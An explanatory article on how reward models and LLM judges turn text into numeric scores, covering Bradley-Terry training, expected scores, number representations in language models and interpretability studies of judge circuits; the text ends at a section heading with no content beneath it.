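# How reward models and LLM judges represent numeric scores

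## How do reward models and LLM judges produce a number?

Reward models and LLM judges are AI systems that grade the output of other AI systems. Both start from a large language model (LLM), a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one real number, such as 3.7 or −12.4. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade, and it writes its grade as text, such as "Score: 7" or a verdict that the first answer is better.

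Developers in 2026 use these grades at most stages of building a language model. Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Reward models learn from comparisons between responses. People used to make nearly all of these comparisons, but AI judges now make many of them, largely because they are cheaper. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more and that of an AI comparison at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but not very biased, while AI comparisons are consistent but biased. Judges also score benchmarks and filter training data, and *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency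 in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) lists content moderation as another use.

### The reward model

An ordinary LLM ends in a large matrix that turns the network's last internal state into one number for every token in its vocabulary, tens of thousands of them. To make a reward model, developers take that matrix off and put a much smaller part, a linear head, in its place:

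r = w · h + b

Here r is the reward, and h is the list of internal values (activations) that the network has computed by the last token, after reading the prompt and the whole response. The vector w has the same length as h and holds weights that the model learns in training, and b is a constant. The dot multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. The head therefore measures how far h extends along one fixed direction, the reward direction w. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) analyzes two open reward models. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 entries, but only its component along w affects the reward. The other model, ArmoRM, scores 19 objectives separately and weights them according to the prompt, so it has no single w, and Nadaf uses the average of the 19 directions.

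The training data are pairs. For one prompt there is a response that the rater chose and another that the rater rejected, usually with no mark attached to either. To get from pairs to scores, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It gives every item a hidden positive strength and sets A's chance of beating B to A's share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, this becomes

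P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B, and r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. The logistic function, σ, maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If r_A is 1 higher than r_B, the probability is 0.73, and if it is 3 higher, the probability is 0.95.

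Training then minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs. This loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. Training therefore acts mostly on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, though it still favours a slightly wider gap on pairs that the model already ranks well.

As Lambert stresses, the formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities or the loss, and the constant b cancels out of every comparison, so a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the loss would also stay the same if the model added a different constant for each prompt. This training therefore doesn't guarantee that a response scoring 4 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another.

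Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the higher-scoring response is preferred, but in practice the unit differs between models. Nadaf ran two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, on roughly 695 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Depending on the category, the average gap between the two responses in a pair was 4.5 to 9.4 for Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Yet on a smaller diagnostic set, the two models picked the better response about equally often, 93.5% and 94.2% of the time. A gap of 0.1 is therefore large for ArmoRM but negligible for Skywork. By the formula, a gap of 9.4 would mean odds of about 12,000 to 1, but whether wider gaps correspond to stronger preferences at all is an empirical question.

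### The LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that still outputs probabilities for the tokens in its vocabulary but is prompted to grade responses. The prompt contains the instructions, the user's question, the response or responses to grade, and often a rubric, which is a written list of grading criteria.

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response and rates it on a scale. A typical template, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), has the judge write out its reasoning and then rate the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. The best-known pairwise prompt, from the chat model benchmark MT-Bench, includes instructions to disregard the length and order of the answers and to finish with a code for A, B or a tie. Such instructions do not remove the effect of order, so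 many researchers run each comparison twice with the responses swapped and average the results. In a hybrid of the two methods, the judge sees both responses and gives each its own score.

According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise comparison is central to collecting preference data, while pointwise scoring matters for tasks that require an absolute mark, such as grading a student's proof against a reference solution.

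Rubrics can be long and specific. Lambert reproduces one with ten criteria for a request that a museum curator might make. Some are hard rules, such as a requirement that the response contain exactly five artifacts, and others are looser principles about clarity and engagement. In other rubrics each criterion has a numerical weight, so that a program can combine the separate verdicts into one score. Much of what seems to be a judge's own strictness comes from the rubric in its prompt. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares how the rubric's content, its layout, the rule for combining the checks and the choice of judge model affect strictness, and finds that content dominates.

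The rating is a token like any other. At the rating's position in the output, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The software then prints the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A printed "4" can come from a judge that assigned 4 a probability of 0.95, or from one that assigned it 0.4 and spread the rest over 3 and 5.

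The expected score keeps this information:

E = Σ r · P(r)

The sum runs over the permitted ratings r, and P(r) is the probability the judge assigns to the token for r. Researchers often rescale these probabilities first so that they add up to 1. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to the ratings 3, 4 and 5 for one response, and 0.05, 0.6 and 0.35 for another. The judge prints a 4 for both, but their expected scores are 3.9 and 4.3.

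That difference often carries information about quality. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the expected score with the most likely token across four judges and several formats, using pairs with known human preferences. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With pointwise ratings from 1 to 9 and no written reasoning, it raised accuracy on RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. Some of the gain comes from breaking ties, which are common because judges concentrate their ratings on a few values. Written reasoning shrinks the advantage. When GPT-4o wrote its reasoning first, the spread of its ratings fell from about 10% of the scale to about 4%, because the reasoning had already largely determined the number. These models date from 2024,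 and the size of the effect may well differ in newer ones.

A judge's number comes from a scale whose endpoints, steps and perhaps a description of each step are stated in words in the prompt, so a reader can look up what a 7 out of 10 for accuracy means. A reward model's number has no such scale, so a reward of 7 has no meaning until someone compares it with other rewards from the same model. The judge may not apply the scale in its prompt, though. Feldhus and colleagues gave the model Gemma-3-12B two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity at 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and it answered "No" to a yes-or-no question about whether they were similar.

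### Reading and editing activations

To find out what such a number stands for inside the network, researchers have to examine the activations that produce it. Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The network carries a vector, called the residual stream, at every token position, and each layer reads this vector and adds the result of its computation back in. The main components of a layer are attention heads, which move information between positions, and feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, which work on one position at a time. Because the updates add up, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream at any depth as a combination of everything that earlier components added to it.

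A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on these activation vectors while the model stays frozen. It might predict the human rating of a response, for example. If it predicts that rating well on new examples, the activations contain information about the rating that a simple formula can extract.

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show which rating a judge would print if it stopped there. It needs no training. For a reward model, Nadaf replaces the vocabulary matrix with w to get a provisional reward at each layer. The method assumes that intermediate layers encode information the same way as the last one, which is not always true.

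Activation patching uses two inputs, such as a summary and a damaged copy of it. The researcher runs the model on both, copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and measures how much the output changes. *Beyond Scores* (2026) applies this method to models that judge summaries. In some of its experiments, the output is the expected score on a 1–5 scale. A result of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the undamaged summary's rating.

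Ablation removes part of a model's computation to test what gets worse without it. The researcher sets a component's output to zero or to its average, or deletes a single direction from an activation vector. Since removing several middle layers harms almost any ability, Feldhus and colleagues compare each ablation with the removal of an equally large random set of components.

Steering multiplies a chosen vector by a strength the researcher sets, then adds the result to the activations. If the vector corresponds to "better response", the score should rise as the strength increases.

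### Decodable, influential, used

These tools support claims of different strength, and *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes three. Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. It has causal influence if editing the activations changes the output. It is in use if the model relied on it to reach its verdict in an unedited run.

Decodability is the easiest property to show, but it is also the easiest to overrate. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reviews early experiments in which probes recovered linguistic properties that the model did not need for its task, and others in which probes did well on arbitrarily assigned labels. A probe's success may therefore be due in large part to its own training.

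How well a probe can decode a number from a model's activations may not match how much those activations affect the model's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a small vision transformer to count between one and ten simple shapes in an image. The model reads its final answer from a summary token. By the middle layers, a probe could recover the count from this token with about 90% accuracy, but patching in the summary token from an image with a different count did not change the answer until the last layers. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the tokens covering the shapes, yet patching a single one of these tokens could flip the answer from 1 to 2. The study tested one model on a toy task with 20 pairs of images, so it shows that this mismatch can happen but not that it is common.

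Mukherjee and Sitaram found something similar in 39 LLM judges. They measured how early in the network an edit could flip a judge's verdict and how much better a probe did than the verdict itself. The two measures were essentially unrelated (rank correlation 0.06).

Showing that a model uses a representation is even harder than showing that the representation influences its output. An edit can push the network into a state that no real input would produce, and the output may then change through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. Nadaf's software checks for this by measuring how far a patched activation lies from those in normal runs and flagging outliers. This check can discredit a bad experiment, but passing it does not prove that the model uses the representation. Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the activations of 41 judges and claim decodability and causal influence, but not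 use.

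## How do language models represent the size of a number?

An LLM judge that prints "7" uses the same token that appears in "7 apples" and "Chapter 7", and it learned a representation of that token during pretraining. Researchers have proposed four main accounts of how such representations encode size, which partly overlap: a logarithmic line, a linear code, a circle for each digit, and a helix. Nearly all of this work concerns ordinary numbers rather than ratings.

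### Logarithmic and linear codes

On a logarithmic number line, equal ratios take up equal distances. 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200, so evenly spaced numbers get closer together as they grow. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for such a line in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the models' activations for numbers from 1 to 20 and numbers close to 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each activation vector to a single coordinate, its position along the direction in which the data vary most.

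Their index measures how much the spacing between groups grows from one power of ten to the next. Linear spacing would give a factor of 10, and logarithmic spacing a factor of 1. The six models gave factors between 0.54 and 1.33, which is logarithmic or close to it. But when the researchers replaced PCA with a method that picks the direction best matching the numbers, the factors rose to between 1.15 and 14.87, so the result depends partly on the method. Larger numbers also take up more tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, random letter strings of matching lengths gave almost the same factor as numbers (0.53 against 0.54), which suggests that some of the compression reflects token length rather than the size of the number.

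*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) is compatible with a logarithmic number line, although researchers usually cite it as evidence against one. Zhu, Dai and Sui trained linear probes on the activations of three models as they read addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values, and small neural networks did no better as probes than linear regressions. The probes predicted log₂(x) rather than x, so "linearly" in the title means that position along a straight direction in activation space tracks the logarithm of the number.

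The encoding that these probes read is imprecise, and their estimates came within 1% of the true number less than half the time. The encoding does affect the model's answers. When Zhu and colleagues added the probe's direction to Mistral-7B's activations, the model gave a larger sum in up to 73% of cases.

### Circles and a helix

A rough sense of size can't explain how models do exact arithmetic. The errors they make point to something else. Asked for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, took this as a sign that models store digits separately. They trained probes to place each digit t on a circle:

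circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

On this circle, 9 sits next to 0, as on a dial. The probes recovered every digit of a number with 91% accuracy in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe for the whole value, which placed all the numbers up to 2,000 on one large circle, was right less than 1% of the time. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should change it by 5, for example turning 375 into 325, but this edit produced exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of attempts and something close to it in about half.

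Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined circles with a line. They modelled the activation vector for a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The bracket holds nine values computed from a, and the matrix C, fitted to the model's activations, assigns each value a direction in activation space. The first value is a itself, which grows steadily. The other eight form four cosine and sine pairs, which go round a circle once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively. The pair with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, the pair with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the pair with period 100 makes one turn between 0 and 99. The name comes from the helix that a point traces when it circles while moving forward.

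Researchers tested the helix formula by patching its approximation of a number into a run on a different addition problem and measuring how much the logit of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, an older open model, patching in the true activations raised the logit by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the helix and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. The helix did less well on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, where a generic PCA approximation beat it. Models' representations of numbers probably have additional structure that the helix doesn't capture.

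The periodic part of the representation is common across language models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, used wave-based probes to decode numbers in ordinary sentences and reached over 90% accuracy in most of the layers and models they tried. OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its number embeddings (the vectors a model looks up for each token) deviate from the periodic pattern, according to *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025).

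However, a periodic pattern alone is weak evidence of how a model represents numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in training text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 signal than a transformer trained on the same data, but linear probes on the LSTM predicted a number's last digit no better than chance.

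### Weber's law in transformers

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of logarithmic and linear spacing. Weber's law, from the study of human perception, holds that the smallest difference people can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size. A logarithmic code with constant noise would produce this pattern.

Cacioli registered the hypotheses in advance and tested two main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The stimuli were 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres, each placed in five short sentences such as "The number 40 is a quantity". For every pair of numbers, Cacioli measured the distance between their activation vectors and checked whether the plain difference |n₁ − n₂| or the logarithmic difference |log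 n₁ − log n₂| predicted it better.

Logarithmic distance fitted the models' representations of numbers better than linear distance in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of quantity and the upper 16 layers of each model. In Llama's best layers, it explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distances between these representations, against 14% to 32% for linear distance. The number of digits explained far less than logarithmic size did, and unrelated nouns matched to the numbers for frequency showed no such gradient. Logarithmic distance also fitted better in a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, though less closely. The training text may be the cause. In a sample of about six million whole numbers from web pages, small numbers were much more common than large ones, and theories of efficient coding predict logarithmic compression for such data. Cacioli did not vary the training data,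 so this explanation remains untested.

The same logarithmic geometry went with quite different behaviour across models and tasks. Llama picked the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", 78.5% of the time, and did better as the ratio between them grew. It needed a difference of about 20%, which is within the human range, although the confidence interval runs from 4% to 36%. Mistral scored 74.8%, but its accuracy followed the absolute difference more closely than the ratio. Both models performed at chance on durations and distances, even though they had the same geometry there. They may have struggled with unit conversion, since the questions mixed units such as days and years. Cacioli planned a single-unit version but did not run it. Llama's base model, before instruction tuning, had the same geometry but scored 50%, which is chance, on the number comparisons.

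A stronger logarithmic pattern also did not mean a larger effect on the models' answers. Cacioli steered the models along a direction that a probe had linked to logarithmic size, and compared the change in their answers with the change from random directions. In Llama, the probe's direction had 4.1 times the effect of random directions at layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was modest, but only 1.2 times at layer 23, where it was strongest. The ratios differed much less in Mistral (2.9 and 2.3). These results are weaker evidence than those from the 96 cells. Even at layer 5, the probability of an answer moved by just 2.8 percentage points, and the probe had 4,096 dimensions to fit 26 numbers, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. The article also gives conflicting figures for the size of the layer-23 effect (0.001 and 0.011) and for Mistral's accuracy on plain digit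 comparisons (50.0% and 99.4%), which undermines its claim that Mistral cannot use its number representations for comparison.

Zhu and colleagues' linear probes decoded the logarithms of numbers, so their results agree with the finding that models represent size logarithmically. Cacioli reconciles the logarithmic and linear findings less simply, by correctly pointing out that a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range, so linear probes can succeed on it. Digit circles are compatible with either a logarithmic or a linear representation of size, because activations have thousands of dimensions and can hold a rough size and exact digits at once.

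A linear probe can fit well even when the underlying representation is curved. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, but the model represented the counts along a twisting curve in six dimensions. Individual features responded to wider ranges as the count rose, so precision fell for larger counts, much as it does in animals. Moving the activations to another point on the curve changed where the model inserted a line break.

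### Magnitudes that models hold but do not state

A model can also represent sizes more accurately than it answers questions about them. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Linear probes on the activations identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. The models' answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1, a larger model, answered 94% correctly, but its activations are not public.

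Part of the gap comes from the prompt, which contained one worked example. Two of the models nearly always copied its pattern and named the second number. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and to 95% when the training also rewarded activations from which a probe could read the comparison. The models' activations had contained the information, but the models had not learned to use it for this question. Similarly, a judge that gives the same rating to two responses of different quality may still separate them in its activations.

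### Does this geometry affect ratings?

If rating digits inherit a logarithmic code, the step from 1 to 2 would have a length of ln 2 = 0.69, and the step from 9 to 10 would have a length of ln(10/9) = 0.11, about a sixth as much. The same amount of noise would then make a judge confuse 9 with 10 far more often than 1 with 2. The judge would separate ratings worst at the top of the scale, which would matter most when all the responses are good.

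This is only a hypothesis, and no published study appears to have tested it on rating tokens. One test would be to relabel a 1–10 scale as 101–110. The logarithmic steps would then all be tiny and nearly equal, so any weakness specific to the top of the scale should disappear.

Existing studies give little evidence that models represent larger numbers as closer together within the range that ratings use. AlQuabeh and colleagues measured spacing between powers of ten, and Zhu and colleagues used no single-digit numbers. Cacioli included 1 to 10, but pairs within that range make up only 45 of the 325 pairs of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at the digits 0 to 9 and found that distances between nearby numbers grew roughly linearly. All of these studies examined numbers that a model reads in its prompt, whereas a rating is a number that the model chooses. The final layer can give 9 and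 10 very different logits even if their input representations lie close together.

The closest behavioural evidence also counts against the hypothesis, though indirectly. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on many numeric ranges. They converted every score to a 0–100 scale and counted how often it differed by more than 10 points from the converted 0–5 score. It did so for 14.2% of responses on a range of 1 to 2 and 16.0% on a range of 6 to 7, although the second range is less than a quarter as long in logarithmic terms. On a range of 6.2 to 7.2, which has almost the same logarithmic length as 6 to 7, the figure was 81.5%. For this judge, awkward endpoints evidently mattered much more than logarithmic length. According to earlier work reviewed in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), judges often crowd their ratings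 towards the middle of a scale, which a logarithmic code would not predict. Judges also favour particular digits for other reasons.

A rating digit may instead work as a label, like a letter grade. Standard training encourages this because the usual loss, as *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025) points out, ignores the distance between digits. If the correct score is 8, the loss penalizes probability placed on 7 as much as probability placed on 1. Judges can also score without digits. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), judges that gave letter grades still reached correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 with human scores, and switching to Roman numerals mostly helped GPT-4o and mostly hurt three other judges.

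The labels seem to have an order, since using the expected score improved accuracy in the tests by Wang and colleagues. They also seem to carry associations from ordinary text. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares a scale from 1 to 7 with one from −3 to 3, which has the same seven steps. For toxicity ratings, 20% of the judge set-ups were off by more than 0.2 points on average with the 1 to 7 scale, compared with 73% with the −3 to 3 scale. For sentiment, which runs naturally from negative to positive, the figures were 3% and 0%. Reversing a scale so that 1 means best, as *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) does, can separate these associations from the meaning that the prompt assigns to each number.

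## Where inside an LLM judge does a rating form?

A judge's rating depends on how the prompt asks for it, whether the digit carries a sense of size or works as a plain label. Gemma-3-12B gave the two sentences about the boy jumping into a lake a 3 out of 5 for similarity and answered "No" to the yes-or-no question. The sentences describe the same scene, so a good judge would have given a high rating and a "Yes". The model's two answers are not strictly contradictory, since 3 is the midpoint of the scale and a judge might reserve "Yes" for a 4 or above.

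Format-induced inconsistency occurs when a model grades the same text differently because the prompt asks for a different kind of answer. The model might form one judgment and convert it badly into a digit or a word, in which case a better way of reading that judgment from the model would fix the problem. Or it might form a separate judgment for each format, leaving no common judgment to read.

### Tracing a rating back through the network

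Feldhus and colleagues argue for the first explanation. They tested five instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters), Gemma-3 (12 and 27 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Across five tasks, the models rated the grammar of a sentence, the logical consistency of two statements, the similarity of two sentences, the positivity of a Yelp review and the helpfulness of a chatbot's response.

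For each task, the researchers built 100 to 500 minimal pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair have the same instructions and the same number of tokens, but the texts to be graded deserve opposite ratings, such as a five-star review and a one-star review. Any difference between the two expected scores must therefore come from the text being graded. One prompt is used for the "clean" run and the other for the "corrupted" run.

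The next step is to find which connections inside the network carry that difference. A connection, or edge, links one component's output to a later component's input, for example an MLP in layer 20 to an attention head in layer 45. For the grammar task, Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges, which is too many to patch one at a time. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each edge with a shortcut called edge attribution:

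effect ≈ (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R

S is the sending component's output in each run. The gradient ∇R measures how much a small change in the receiving component's input would change the expected score. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. The formula assumes that the score changes linearly with that input, which is only roughly true in a neural network, so the researchers checked the highest-ranked edges by patching them directly.

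They started from the corrupted run, restored the top k edges to their clean values, and computed

recovery = (E_patched − E_corrupted) / (E_clean − E_corrupted)

where E is the expected score. If the clean text scores 4.6, the corrupted text 1.4 and the patched run 4.4, recovery is 3.0 / 3.2, or 0.94.

In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 or fewer edges recovered nearly all of the difference, while the same number of random edges recovered almost none. Gemma-3-27B needed only five edges for helpfulness. Two of the four exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on helpfulness and on reviews, where recovery stayed near zero. The other two were Llama-3.1-8B on reviews, where recovery peaked at about 0.4, and on logical consistency, where it climbed slowly.

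A rating therefore usually depends on a small part of the network, but which part is less certain. A second, slower algorithm tested edges one by one on two models and ten pairs of texts. Of all the edges that either method chose, only 2% to 3% were chosen by both. The overlap in components was larger, at 16% to 31%. Several different sets of edges may be able to carry the same judgment.

### Separating the judgment from the format

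Feldhus and colleagues then traced the circuit for a second prompt, which used the same texts but required a word, such as "Yes" or "No", instead of a rating. They call the shared part of the two circuits the "latent evaluator" and the parts unique to each the "task formatters". Any two overlapping circuits can be divided this way, so the division alone does not show that the shared part does the judging.

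In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for different rating tasks shared about 50% to 60% of their components. Of the 17 attention heads in the grammar circuits, three served both the rating and the yes-or-no answer, nine served only the rating, and five served only the yes-or-no answer. The three shared heads are in the last three layers, while the rating-only heads range from layer 6 to layer 44, so the heads are not arranged with judging first and formatting second.

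Under the logit lens, the shared components mapped to words such as "confirm", "verify" and "identical" in both formats between about 50% and 85% of the way through the networks. Near the end, these words gave way to digits in the rating prompts and to words such as "true" and "false" in the others. In Gemma-3-12B, preparation for a number starts much earlier. From layer 25 of 48, some MLP features were active on every rating prompt and indicated only that a number would come next. Fewer features tracked which number it would be, and some of the clearest of these appeared in the last two layers.

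The researchers tested whether the latent evaluator specialises in judging by setting its components to zero and giving the models tests of factual knowledge. The control removed random sets with the same number of attention heads and MLPs. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the evaluator's ten components cut accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, while random removal cut it to 20%. Accuracy on verifying claims stayed above 80%, compared with 48% for the control. Three other models also lost no more accuracy than the control on nearly every test. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose accuracy on clinical questions fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% for the control. In a separate experiment, disrupting the evaluator's edges made the models' ratings collapse.

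Feldhus and colleagues conclude that four of the five models have a specialised module for judging. The ablations give this only partial support:

- On a test of pure recall, where the model completes a factual sentence, removing the evaluator cut Qwen2.5-7B from 45% to 5% and Llama-3.1-8B from 63% to 6%. Random removal was about as harmful, but a part whose loss wipes out recall is hardly specific to judging.
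- The random sets matched the evaluator in size and type but not in depth. They could include early layers, whose loss tends to damage everything that follows.
- In Gemma-3-27B, the evaluator consisted of only three MLPs, and on the main knowledge tests neither its removal nor the random removal did much harm. That comparison can't show specialisation.
- The experiment on ratings used a different intervention. It replaced activations with values from the text that deserved the opposite rating, so a change in the rating was to be expected.

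The shared components clearly matter for ratings, but the evidence that they do little else is weak.

### Moving a judgment from one format to another

A more direct test is to copy the judgment from one prompt to another. The researchers ran a model on a rating prompt whose text earned an expected score above 4 and saved the latent evaluator's activations. They then ran the same model on a yes-or-no prompt about a bad text, which it would normally reject, and replaced the evaluator's activations with the saved ones. If these components carry a judgment that both formats use, the answer should change to "Yes", or to "Entailment" for logical consistency, which has three possible labels.

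The percentage of pairs in which the answer flipped varied enormously:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Logical consistency | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | not reported | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Reviews | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Helpfulness | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

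\* 26 pairs or fewer

Qwen2.5-7B behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. On helpfulness, the transplant raised the average probability of "Yes" from 1.6% to 96.9%. The model never printed "5", so the transplant changed the verdict, but the yes-or-no prompt still determined the form of the answer. On three tasks with more than 26 pairs each, at least 99% of answers flipped.

Most other combinations failed. Of the 24 in the table, only six exceed 90%, and two of those results are based on just 12 and 26 pairs. Sixteen are at 41% or lower, including eleven below 10%.

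One of the two explanations Feldhus and colleagues offer for the failures is competition between labels. Logical consistency has three possible answers, so the transplanted signal may spread across them without making any one the most likely. A logit-lens analysis of Gemma-3-27B fits this explanation. The late components spread their output fairly evenly over the three consistency labels but concentrated it on one answer for similarity. But competing labels can't explain why Qwen2.5-14B's answer flipped in only 5.1% of similarity pairs, or Gemma-3-27B's in only 1.1% of reviews, because those questions have only two answers.

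The other explanation is that formatters become more selective in larger models. The two Qwen models fit this, since their flip rate falls with size from 100% to 41% on helpfulness and from 66% to 31% on reviews. The two Gemma models give it little support, because their flip rate on reviews rises slightly with size, from 0.0% to 1.1%, and their helpfulness rates come from too few pairs to tell whether they differ.

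The successes would also be more convincing if the study reported a control that transplants activations from a badly rated text, which should leave the answer at "No". Overwriting many components at once might push a model towards "Yes" whatever judgment they carried.

Transfer in the opposite direction, from a confident "Yes" into a rating prompt, raised the expected score for most pairs in roughly three quarters of the combinations, but usually by very little. The printed rating reached 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs, except for Llama-3.1-8B on helpfulness (58%) and Gemma-3-12B on similarity (38%). For Qwen2.5-7B on grammar, the transplant lowered the expected score from 2.29 to 1.65, although the transfer from rating to yes-or-no had worked in all 26 pairs. This asymmetry suggests that the shared components do not hold one judgment in a form that both formats can use.

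### One judgment, or one for each format?

A simpler possible explanation for a failed transplant is that the evaluator's own activity depends on the format. The same components could take part in both tasks but represent a good text differently in each. Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the formatters cause the failure, mainly because a single direction in the evaluator's activations seems to represent how favourable a judgment is.

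To find this direction, the researchers averaged the difference between the evaluator's activations for good and bad texts over many pairs. They then added this vector to the activations on a different task. A vector from grammar ratings, added at twice its natural strength, raised the average expected score for logical consistency from 2.75 to 4.94 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.32 to 4.98 in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length lowered the score in all 20 runs on Gemma-3-12B. The researchers also trained a one-dimensional direction inside a single attention head of Gemma-3-12B, and steering along it changed the rating of the lake sentences from 3 to 4.

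A vector carried over between the grammar and logic rating tasks when both prompts asked for a digit, but mostly failed to carry over between prompt formats, even within one task. The researchers took a vector from yes-or-no similarity prompts and added it to prompts that asked for a similarity rating. The expected score fell from 2.86 to 2.08 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.40 to 2.74 in Gemma-3-12B. It barely moved in the two largest models, and it rose only from 3.04 to 3.47 in Llama-3.1-8B.

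That pattern supports the rival explanation more than Feldhus and colleagues allow. The vector could partly encode "print a higher digit" instead of "this text is good", and the random vectors cannot rule that out. In their appendix, they attribute the failure between formats to "a missing steerable direction", which is hard to reconcile with a judgment that reaches every formatter intact. Steering on a reversed scale, where 1 means best, would help to separate the possibilities, because a vector for quality should lower the digit and a vector for high digits should raise it.

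The trained direction contains information about quality. Across five models and three tasks, its correlation with human labels ranged from 0.30 to 0.89, even though it was trained only on the models' own ratings. On helpfulness, it beat the printed rating in four of five models. But the expected score is usually a simpler and more accurate way to get a better number from these judges, because it requires only the probabilities of the rating tokens and did better than the direction in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

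For Qwen2.5-7B, there is good evidence that a judgment formed for a rating can also determine a yes-or-no answer. For the other models, the experiments don't settle whether inconsistency comes from the evaluator or the formatter. Both could contribute, and their shares could vary with the task.

### From a planted error to a rating

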